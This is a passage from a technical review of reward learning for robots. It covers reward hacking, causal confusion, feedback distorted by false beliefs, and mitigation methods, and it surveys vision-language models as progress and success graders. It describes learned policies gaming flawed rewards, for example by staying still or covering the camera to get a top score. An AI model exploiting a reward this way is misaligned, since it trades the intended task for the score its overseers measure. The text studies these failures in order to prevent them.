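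This is the worst case, and a real model's errors may fall on behaviours the robot would never choose. But more data of the same kind can lower the mean error without correcting the error that leads the robot to choose the wrong behaviour.

Learned simulators have the same problem. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly. They look for the policy whose value the simulator estimates least accurately and improve the simulator for that policy, rather than minimising the average error. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

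### Can any proxy be safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's average return. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

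One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because it never reverses the true ranking of two sets of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If policies can also involve chance, the safe proxies are no longer safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

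Suppose that in the drawer task, opening the drawer gently is worth 1, opening it roughly is worth 0.5 and leaving it shut is worth 0. The proxy reward is 1 for any open drawer, so it scores gentle and rough opening equally but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. One policy opens the drawer gently in 80% of attempts, another opens it roughly in 90%, and both otherwise leave it shut. The rough policy has the higher proxy return (0.9 versus 0.8) but the lower true return (0.45 versus 0.8).

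The result still holds when the set of policies is limited to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies, but a neural network can usually represent a continuous range of them.

Under this definition, ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if the two policies are almost equally good or training would never produce them. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. The theorem therefore means engineers shouldn't expect to certify a learned reward as safe under all optimisation, but it doesn't estimate how often one will fail. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before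 deployment.

### Features that merely accompany success

Like photographs of success, comparisons can fail to show which of two features matters. Suppose that in every comparison, the preferred clip ends with the drawer open and the gripper still, while the other ends with the drawer shut and the gripper moving. A reward model that gives 2 points for an open drawer predicts each choice with probability 0.88. A model that gives 2 points for a still gripper does equally well on these comparisons and on any test set collected in the same way. But a robot trained with the second model can get the points by never moving.

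A single comparison between a moving arm with an open drawer and a still arm with a shut drawer would distinguish the two rewards, whereas more comparisons of the existing kind would not.

*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* was an early systematic study of such errors. It found them in three robot benchmark tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching a person's itch. The learned rewards were highly sensitive to irrelevant features in the data and to the size of the reward model. A larger model can fit more accidental patterns, so increasing its size does not fix the problem by itself.

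### Feedback from people who misunderstand the world

Feedback can also be sincere and consistent but still misleading. If someone wrongly believes that the drawer's handle is loose, they may prefer clips where the arm pulls weakly. A program designed on the assumption that they know the handle is firm will infer that they dislike strong pulls.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether beliefs affect feedback in this way. In their randomised trial, 211 people, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and only the information about the ground differed:

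1. Participants saw maps showing either dry grass or ice. They rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and planned a route themselves, which gave a baseline.
2. A text then told them either that the ground was stable or that it was extremely slippery near the holes. The researchers assigned both the pictures and the text at random.
3. Participants rated the risk of slipping again.
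4. They gave three kinds of feedback on new maps. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a route to correct it, and placed obstacles that made Elfie stop and replan.

Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they could not learn from the results. For each map, the researchers had calculated the best routes for stable and for slippery ground, and they measured which routes each person's feedback matched more closely.

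They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here perceived risk. The table compares people told the ground was stable with people told it was slippery. All figures are in standard deviations.

| | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in perceived risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Shift in feedback per unit of perceived risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
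| Shift towards riskier routes through perceived risk | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Remaining shift towards riskier routes | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Its 95% confidence intervals, 0.29 to 0.92 for grass and 0.15 to 0.55 for ice, are both above zero. Perceived risk accounts for about 56% of the total shift with grass pictures and 33% with ice.

The evidence that the text changed people's feedback is strong because the researchers assigned the text at random. The split between the last two rows is less certain because the researchers did not assign perceived risk. A single five-point rating may also miss part of what people believed, and some participants may have taken the text as a hint about which route to choose.

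The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not remove it. However, Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward model on the feedback, and their grid, with its explicit warning about ice, is much simpler than a robot's surroundings.

The routes were calculated with a reward that subtracted 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. On slippery ground, a tile beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping in, an expected loss of about 33 points, so a detour of several steps was worthwhile. If a program correctly models the ground as stable, the risk of slipping can't explain the detour. The program then has to infer that the person dislikes the edges or likes long walks, and the robot would avoid safe shortcuts.

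One remedy is to estimate a person's beliefs and reward together. Gong and Zhang proposed a method for this in 2020, cited by Shaheen and colleagues, and showed that ignoring false beliefs can lead a program to infer the opposite of what someone wants. But feedback alone is often not enough to distinguish beliefs from reward. Asking people what they expect to happen, as in the slipping question, would supply some of the missing evidence. Letting them watch the robot might also correct their beliefs, unless they are so cautious that they never let it try the action they are wrong about.

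### Staying close to known behaviour

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training data, so one option is to penalise the robot for departing from that behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how large the penalty should be. They start with a base policy, such as an existing controller, and assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions this policy visits. They define a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's.

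They then prove a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is computed by dividing how often the new policy visits each state and action by how often the base policy does, averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. A policy that always does something the base policy does once in 1,000 times has a χ² of 999. The bound does not cover a policy that does anything the base policy never does.

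Maximising the right-hand side is equivalent to maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²). In the opening example, λ is about 0.035 if the base policy picks all 1,000 behaviours equally often. The table shows what happens when the robot picks at random from the behaviours the model scores highest.

| Robot picks from | Model's score | Penalty | Score minus penalty | True value |
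| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The top 100 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| The top 10 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| The top one | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0 |

Of these four, the top 100 has the highest penalised score, and there the robot picks the useless behaviour only 1% of the time. But the penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is, not on whether it is bad, so a policy that always picked the truly best behaviour would also lose 1.10 and score −0.10.

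Many systems instead penalise differences in the actions that the two policies choose in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can fail on long tasks because small differences add up. In their insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They tested both penalties on simulated tasks where training on the proxy alone led to hacking. The table gives the median true return over five runs, and higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

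| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on states and actions prevented the collapse in every task, but its improvement over the base policy varied widely. It closed about 86% of the gap to the true-reward policy in the insulin task, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results with the best penalty weight for each method, and finding that weight requires the true reward. None of the tasks used a physical robot.

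A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. It reports better worst-case performance and more stable training than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach reduces the appeal of actions whose value is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures uncertainty by how much several value estimates disagree (σ_m) and how much several annotators disagree (σ_h). With the settings in the paper, the learner picks the action with the highest value of

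score = mean value / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

An action with a mean value of 5 and a σ of 1 from each source scores 1.67, so the learner prefers an action known to be worth 3. But the formula only works for positive values. An action with a mean of −4 and the same uncertainty scores −1.33, so the learner prefers it to one known to be worth −3.

In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, standard deep Q-learning visited the traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes. Singha's method visited them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. In a smaller grid, trap visits fell from about 16 to 4 when discounting was based only on disagreement between value estimates, to 9 when it was based only on disagreement between annotators, and to about zero when it was based on both.

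These results are weak evidence about how the method would work with real feedback. The annotators were programs, and Singha made one of them five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the data contained a warning where the learner needed it. The learner may also have avoided the traps without doing the task. Its average true return in the smaller grid was −4.0, which is what an agent gets if it takes all 40 steps, at −0.1 each, without reaching the goal. Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots, but not on physical ones.

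Disagreement between reward models or between annotators reveals only the errors they don't share. Several models trained on the same clips may all reward a still gripper. If every annotator wrongly believes the handle is loose, their answers will agree.

### Checking an update before accepting it

In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, proposed checking what an experience would teach the robot before letting it learn from that experience. The method works as follows:

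1. The robot takes an action and receives a reward. If the reward is close to what its reward model predicted, the program stores the experience as usual.
2. If not, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains one on the stored data and the other on the same data plus the new experience, for the same number of updates.
3. It runs both resulting policies in a simulator and scores them with the current reward model and value estimates, which stay fixed during the comparison.
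4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the episode.

For example, in a modified arm-reaching task, the arm received a spurious 50 points for staying in one small region for 15 frames. A copy that learns from this reward starts going there instead of to the target, so it scores worse under the old reward model and the program rejects the experience.

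If the scores are within ε of the true returns, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy worse by at most 2ε. This limit applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still add up.

In four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners hacked the proxy reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the control tasks. None of the tests used a physical robot. On a physical robot, running both policies would require a good simulator, and every rejection would require a reset.

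The method also needs some initial data without hacking. In one grid world, 300 training steps on hacking-free data were enough, but without any such data, the method gave no protection. Much of the benefit may come from this initial data. Freezing the initial reward model, without any checks, matched the true-reward learner in five of the seven tasks, though it failed badly where that model contained errors.

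The check does not catch a flaw that the initial reward model already contains. For example, if that model has learned to reward every centimetre of outward movement, a copy that repeatedly moves the drawer in and out gets a higher score, and the program accepts the update.

Opryshko and colleagues also examined whether Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty could have solved their own four grid worlds. They looked for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a cautious initial policy and a hacking policy. In 9 of 16 combinations of task, policy type and distance measure, no such weight existed in any of ten runs. They compared finished policies and did not train with the penalty, and the penalty would work better with an initial policy closer to the ideal one. Still, the result confirms that a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour can rule out the best policy along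 with the hack.

### Asking again as the policy changes

New feedback can correct the reward model where the robot is exploiting it. In the opening example, only one in 500 random comparisons includes the useless behaviour. If each comparison instead includes the behaviour the robot currently chooses, the useless one appears in the next comparison.

Christiano and colleagues' experiments support this, since reward models trained only on early comparisons captured just part of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their repair method only in simulation. It compares each new policy with a reference policy. These comparisons reveal little if the two policies behave alike, so one version can instead compare the two most different policies among those that could still be best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, in small problems where the true return is a weighted sum of known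 features, this version's total loss during learning grows no faster than that of an earlier method, up to a constant factor.

Repeated feedback has been part of successful training on physical robots. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding robot, for example, learned from two rounds of new success labels, but its results don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the reward and how much from extra practice.

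The robot also has to perform a bad behaviour before anyone can reject it, which may be unacceptable if that behaviour breaks the drawer. If the people giving feedback still believe the handle is loose, asking them again will only reinforce the mistake.

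## How do vision-language models turn robot video into reward?

Repeated feedback takes people's time, and most of the reward models described so far cover a single task. A vision-language model (VLM) has already learned from images and text what drawers and handles look like. In principle, it could score a robot's attempt at any task from a video and a written instruction.

### What the model receives and what it returns

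A single camera image is quick to process but can be ambiguous. If the gripper is on the handle of a shut drawer, the arm may be about to pull the drawer open or may have just pushed it shut. A video of the attempt so far shows which. A video of the whole attempt gives the most evidence, but it comes too late to guide that attempt. Other models compare images from before and after an action to find the direction of change. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that errors can accumulate when a program adds up many of these comparisons.

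The model also needs the goal as input. A written instruction is easy to provide but may leave out details, such as how far the drawer should open. A picture of the finished task includes those details, but it can make the reward inaccurate if the camera or the cabinet later changes.

In their survey of 114 methods, Liang and colleagues sort the models by the question that their output answers. Suppose the arm has pulled the middle drawer halfway out and the model returns 0.5. The meaning depends on the kind of model:

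| Output | Question | Meaning of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Is the task done? | There is an even chance that this counts as open |
| Progress | How far along is it? | Half the task is done |
| Comparison | Which of two attempts is better? | The two are equally good |
| Expected return | How much reward is still to come? | The drawer should open in about 69 steps (with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99) |

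A fifth group of hybrid models returns several of these at once.

The same event also affects the outputs differently. If the drawer slips shut, progress should fall sharply, while a verdict of "not done" should not change. How far expected return falls depends on the policy. If the arm always recovers within ten steps, expected return falls only from 0.50 to about 0.45, but if the arm never recovers, expected return falls to 0. A program that measures progress by expected return would therefore hardly penalise a skilled arm for letting the drawer slip.

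When scores are learned from comparisons, no particular score means that the task is done, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged. A robot can use the scores to pick the best of several attempts but not to decide when to stop.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one VLM. The first judges which of two frames is closer to the goal, the second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third decides whether the task is done. They used each version to improve an imitation policy in simulation. All three raised its average success, and the progress version raised it most. However, the progress estimates differed from their training labels by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that difference may come from the labels, which were only the share of the recording that had elapsed.

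### Asking for the progress of shuffled frames

The simplest method is to show a VLM the video and ask how complete the task is in each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that the answers then tend to rise steadily whatever the robot does. Their method, generative value learning (GVL), removes this shortcut without any training:

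1. The program takes 30 frames from the video and shuffles them.
2. It gives the VLM the instruction, the true first frame and the shuffled frames.
3. The VLM gives a completion percentage for each frame in turn, with its earlier answers still in view.
4. The program puts the frames and their percentages back in order.

The first frame has to be identified because a video of a drawer opening, played backwards, looks like one of a drawer closing. Keeping the earlier answers in the model's context makes its estimates consistent with one another.

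Ma, Hejna and colleagues tested the estimates by measuring value-order correlation, the rank correlation between the percentages and time. It ranges from −1, when every later frame scores lower, to 1, when every later frame scores higher. On one set of robot demonstrations, GVL averaged 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the VLM judged each frame separately. On 250 harder household tasks performed with two robot arms, GVL's median was 0.12. Adding one example recording of the task to the prompt raised the median to 0.37.

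A low correlation can also indicate a failed attempt, because failures often contain repeated or aimless movement. In six simulated tasks, counting an attempt as a success when its correlation exceeded 0.5 was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the VLM directly. But an arm that smoothly opened the wrong drawer might pass this test, because those frames could be just as easy to order.

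Ma, Hejna and colleagues then used GVL to train policies on seven real tasks. The policies imitated recorded demonstrations, with more weight on actions followed by a larger rise in estimated progress. They did better than plain imitation on four tasks, the same on one and worse on two. On drawer opening, successes fell from 6 in 10 to 4 in 10. The overhead camera did not show the drawer's progress clearly, and the average value-order correlation was only 0.09. Ten trials per task is too few to trust any single result, but the two tasks that got worse were the two with the lowest correlations.

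### Learning from elapsed time and rewound video

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a progress model instead of prompting an existing one. It left pretrained image and language networks unchanged and trained a small network on top of them. The training data were about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace, plus a large public collection of robot recordings.

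The progress target for frame t of a demonstration with T frames is t/T, so frame 30 of 60 has a target of 0.5. If the program pairs a video with the instruction for a different task, the target is 0 for every frame.

These demonstrations contain no failures, so the program makes some by rewinding the recordings. For example, it might take the first 40 frames of a 60-frame recording of a drawer opening, then append frames 39 down to 30. The drawer appears to slide back in, and the targets rise to 0.67 before falling to 0.5. Without rewinding, the model was much worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks (a rank correlation of 0.56 instead of 0.82).

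The network could also take a shortcut by counting frames, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues marked only the first frame's position. When they marked every frame's position, the scores followed time more closely in new demonstrations (0.85 instead of 0.79), but the ranking of attempts got worse (0.71 instead of 0.82). A reward can therefore follow time more closely in successful demonstrations while becoming less useful for telling success from failure.

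During training, the robot receives the progress score at every step, plus a bonus when a person confirms success. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success from 12% to 68%. An earlier video reward model used in the same way raised it only from 8% to 10%. Some of the tasks were new to the robot and had no demonstrations of their own, but a person still had to reset the scene and judge success.

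### Scoring the change between two states

Labels based on elapsed time depend on how long each stage takes. Suppose reaching the drawer's handle takes 40 frames, gripping it 10 and pulling 10. When the grip is complete, progress by elapsed time is 0.83. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead had people mark the key moments in each recording and gave every stage an equal share of the progress, so the completed grip would count as 0.67.

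Their model receives images of the start, the goal, and the scene before and after a change, from several cameras where possible. It returns a "hop" between −1 and 1. If Φ is progress, the hop is defined as:

- moving forwards: [Φ(after) − Φ(before)] / [1 − Φ(before)]
- moving backwards: [Φ(after) − Φ(before)] / Φ(before)

A change in progress from 0.4 to 0.7 is a hop of 0.5, because the arm has completed half of the remaining task. A change from 0.4 to 0.3 is a hop of −0.25, because the arm has lost a quarter of its progress. The program calculates total progress by applying each hop in turn. Since each hop is a share of the distance left or the distance covered, the total stays between 0 and 1, whereas adding up raw changes could take it outside that range.

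Small errors still accumulate over a long chain of hops, so the program also makes two single-hop estimates of progress, one between the start image and the current image and one between the goal image and the current image. It then averages all three estimates. In tests on three real tasks, using only one estimate lowered success from 85% to between 62.5% and 70%.

Tan and colleagues trained the model on 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video, then adapted it to each new task with one demonstration. Robots trained with it succeeded 95.2% of the time across eight real tasks, after about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice, per task. A comparison system rewarded only for success reached 68.0%, but it used a different learning method, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

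In simulation, the final success rate was almost the same with the progress reward (81.0%) as without it (79.9%). The progress reward mainly sped up learning, as shaping should. With it, the robot needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of its final success rate.

### Grading a finished attempt

The model in *RoboReward* watches the whole video after an attempt and returns one grade:

- **1:** nothing relevant to the goal has changed
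- **2:** there is a small but insufficient change
- **3:** there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are not met
- **4:** only one minor requirement is missing
- **5:** every requirement is met

Its developers chose this scale after an experiment with three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a VLM to predict binary success, a continuous progress score, or progress in five levels, then used each prediction as the reward for improving a policy. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's success signal, while the binary success prediction did much worse. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score and are easier for people to assign consistently.

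This is likely because an error in a yes-or-no verdict changes the whole reward, whereas a success graded 4 instead of 5 still ranks above most failures.

They also tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. They took versions of the five-level model from different stages of training, measured each version's average error on new recordings, and trained policies with each. Accuracy and final policy performance correlated at 0.83, which supports testing a reward model on recordings before using it on a robot. However, the versions all came from one base model and the recordings from the same three tasks, so the correlation may be weaker between unrelated models or on unfamiliar tasks.

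### Making failures from successes

Robot datasets mostly contain successes, so a model trained on them gets few examples that should score low. Real failures take time to collect and label, but developers can make artificial ones by altering successful recordings. The table shows how each method could apply to a recording of a robot opening the middle drawer.

| Change | Example | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
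| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New instruction | Pair the video with "open the top drawer" | The score depends on the instruction | The robot's own mistakes, such as a missed grip |
| Clipping | Stop the video when the gripper reaches the handle | An unfinished task gets partial credit | Attempts that go wrong instead of stopping early |
| Rewinding | Play the pull backwards after the halfway point | Progress can fall | Losses that do not look like a reversed success |

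Real accidents often look different from reversed video. Liang and colleagues give the example of a dropped object, whose fall happens forwards in time. A mug that slips from the gripper falls and may bounce, whereas a mug in a rewound video of a lift returns smoothly to the table. They also distinguish a new instruction from a wrong destination. When a robot puts a mug on the wrong plate, the instruction stays the same and only one relation between objects in the scene is wrong.

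*RoboReward* creates training examples by clipping videos and by writing new instructions for successful ones. One model describes a successful video in detail, and further model calls propose instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A final check rejects examples whose grade doesn't fit the video. This process is too slow to run while a robot practises, so the developers used it once to create training data for a faster model.

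An experiment with their smaller, 4-billion-parameter model shows how much these failures matter. The figures are average errors in grade, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Natural successes and failures only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipping | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipping or new instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The natural attempts come from one type of robot, which also supplied the real failures in the training data. Training on the artificial failures made almost no difference on these attempts. The improvement came from the rest of the benchmark, which covers many other robots, but its failures were generated by the same process as the artificial training examples. The results are therefore better evidence that the model learned to recognise these artificial failures than that it can recognise real ones on new robots.

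### The benchmark and the real-robot test

*RoboReward* tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot, using grades that people had checked. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

| Model | Average error | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 3 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 4 |
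| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 5 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 22 |

The RoboReward models had an advantage because their training and test data came from the same sources and process, though with different task descriptions. The 8-billion-parameter version also had the lowest error on the natural attempts alone, at 0.768 against 0.862 for GPT-5 mini. General models have improved since this comparison, made in January 2026.

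A model's error can vary widely between robots and scenes, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one set of recordings and 1.366 on another, so engineers should test a model on videos of their own robot before using it.

The developers then used three rewards to improve the same policy on a real WidowX arm. A person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while each of the two models gave a grade from 1 to 5. Neither model had been adapted to the tasks. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

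| Reward used for training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Pull a drawer out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

On the drawer task, RoboReward produced most of the improvement that human rewards did, and the difference of two trials in 20 could easily be chance. The gap was larger on the monkey task. The model with lower benchmark error also trained better policies, but two models and two tasks are too few to confirm the correlation seen in simulation.

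### Learning progress, success and preference together

Clipping and rewinding avoid the need to label real failures with progress scores. If an arm grips the drawer's handle, slips, knocks the top drawer and stops, it is hard to score its progress at each moment. It is much easier to judge that the attempt was worse than a successful one.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use such comparisons to learn from failures that have no progress labels. They adapted a VLM with 4 billion parameters to watch two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length does not reveal which is better. It has three outputs:

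- progress at each frame of the first video, with elapsed time as the target for successful demonstrations
- success at each frame of the first video, with only the final frame of a demonstration counting as a success
- which of the two videos better carries out the instruction

The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three outputs. In some datasets, people kept recording after the task was finished, which would have made these labels wrong, so the developers checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

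The model trains on three kinds of video pairs: a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, a video that matches the instruction and one that doesn't, and a normal recording and a rewound copy. The full dataset contains more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. After training, the model can score a single video.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used recordings from new scenes to test what the comparisons add. The ranking measure below, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order, and around 0 if the order is random.

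| Training | Correlation with time in successes | Ranking of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking improved greatly, but the correlation with time hardly changed. Comparisons helped even without real failures, perhaps because pairs with the wrong instruction or rewound video taught the model to tell good attempts from bad ones.

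In one real-robot task, training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. Each model also detected success, which ended the attempt. RoboReward often ended attempts too early because it gave its top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The comparison favours Robometer because it has a separate output for success at each frame, whereas RoboReward was designed to grade finished attempts.

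### Using progress as a potential

The simplest way to train on progress is to use the score itself as the reward at every step, as ReWiND does. As with a per-step reward for gripping the handle, the robot can then collect more reward by waiting than by finishing. If a nearly open drawer scores 0.9, an open one scores 1 and γ is 0.99, the success bonus must exceed 89 to make finishing the better choice when there is no time limit. With 100 steps left, it must exceed about 56.

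Another option is to pay only the gain in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, the scores in between cancel, and the gains over an attempt add up to:

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Rewarding the change in score at each step removes the incentive to linger, but the total reward is then the model's final score minus its first. The robot can't change the first score, so the policy learns to end in whatever state the model scores highest. Suppose the first score is 0 and an open drawer scores 0.95, but the model wrongly gives a score of 1 when the gripper covers the camera. Opening the drawer gives a total reward of 0.95 and covering the camera gives 1, so the policy that maximizes reward covers the camera. Using a single score at the end of the attempt as the whole reward has the same weakness.

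Discounting adds another problem, which Tan and colleagues call a semantic trap. When γ is below 1, the discounted sum of the gains is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The robot therefore gets more reward by reaching a high score early and staying there. A final step that raises the score still adds a little reward, but trying it may not be worth the risk. Suppose the score is 0.9 and there is time for one last pull. The pull has a 0.8 probability of opening the drawer fully, which raises the score by 0.1. Otherwise the drawer slips back and the score falls by 0.6. The average change is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04, so the robot gets more reward on average by stopping.

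Potential-based shaping avoids both problems by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a separate task reward. If a sensor gives 1 for an open drawer, the last pull is worth 0.8 on average, stopping is worth nothing, and covering the camera doesn't help. Errors in the progress score can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best, provided the task reward is correct, the model is fixed, and the potential is zero at the end of each attempt.

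A video model's score may depend on everything that has happened so far, not just the current state. The shaping terms still cancel if the program uses the same score for a given moment in the rewards for the steps before and after it.

Robo-Dopamine uses potential-based shaping. When Tan and colleagues removed it, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots tended to stop when a task was nearly finished.

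However, Robo-Dopamine's task reward comes from the same model, since the program counts the task as done when estimated progress reaches 0.95. The guarantee therefore applies to what the model scores as success, which may differ from what the user wants. If covering the camera raises the estimate to 1, the program gives the task reward for that too, and shaping does not correct the mistake. Guarding against the model's errors requires a success signal that does not share them, such as a sensor on the drawer or the person who confirms success for ReWiND.

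## How well do these models judge what a robot did?

The best vision-language reward models are fairly good at picking the most complete of several finished attempts. They are much worse at detecting when a robot loses progress partway through an attempt, and the usual test of a progress score does not reveal this weakness.

### The usual test, and a clock that passes it

The usual test is value-order correlation (VOC), which checks whether later frames get higher scores, as in Ma, Hejna and colleagues' tests of GVL. The program ranks the n frames by score and takes the difference d between each frame's rank and its position in time. If no two scores are equal,

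VOC = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose five frames of a drawer opening score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The second and third scores are in the wrong order, so VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The test needs no human labels or robot practice, only skilled demonstrations, in which progress should rise with time. But a program that returns the elapsed time without using the video gets a perfect score of 1.

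*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that VOC can also penalise a model for correct progress estimates. Suppose the arm pulls the drawer halfway out, loses its grip so that the drawer slides shut, and then opens it fully. If a model correctly scores five frames of this attempt as 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, it gets a VOC of 0.5, while the clock still gets 1.

One remedy is to play a successful recording forwards and then backwards. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages the correlation of a model's estimates with rising progress in the forward half and with falling progress in the reverse half, so a model that only tracks elapsed time scores 0. The 32-billion-parameter version of TOPReward, which uses a VLM's probability of answering that the task is done, had a VOC of 0.94 but scored only 0.25 on this test. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a VOC of 0.99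 and scored 0.96 on the test.

### Attempts in which time and progress disagree

Reversed video is an artificial example of lost progress. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published a survey along with RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that contains real examples. Its 1,117 videos show five types of robot attempting 52 tasks under the control of learned policies, so nobody staged the failures. Annotators marked when the robot completed part of the task and when it lost progress. A program then turned these marks into a progress score that can fall as well as rise.

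Four groups of videos separate success from the signs that usually accompany it:

| Contrast | Example from the benchmark | What it might look like with the drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion without effect | Wiping with an empty gripper | Pulling after the gripper has slipped off the handle |
| Broken constraint | Putting a product in the wrong basket | Opening the top drawer |
| Achievement later lost | Shelving a book, then knocking the shelf over | Letting the open drawer slide shut |
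| Hidden view | A wrist camera that misses a placement | An arm that blocks the view of the drawer |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

### Choosing among finished attempts

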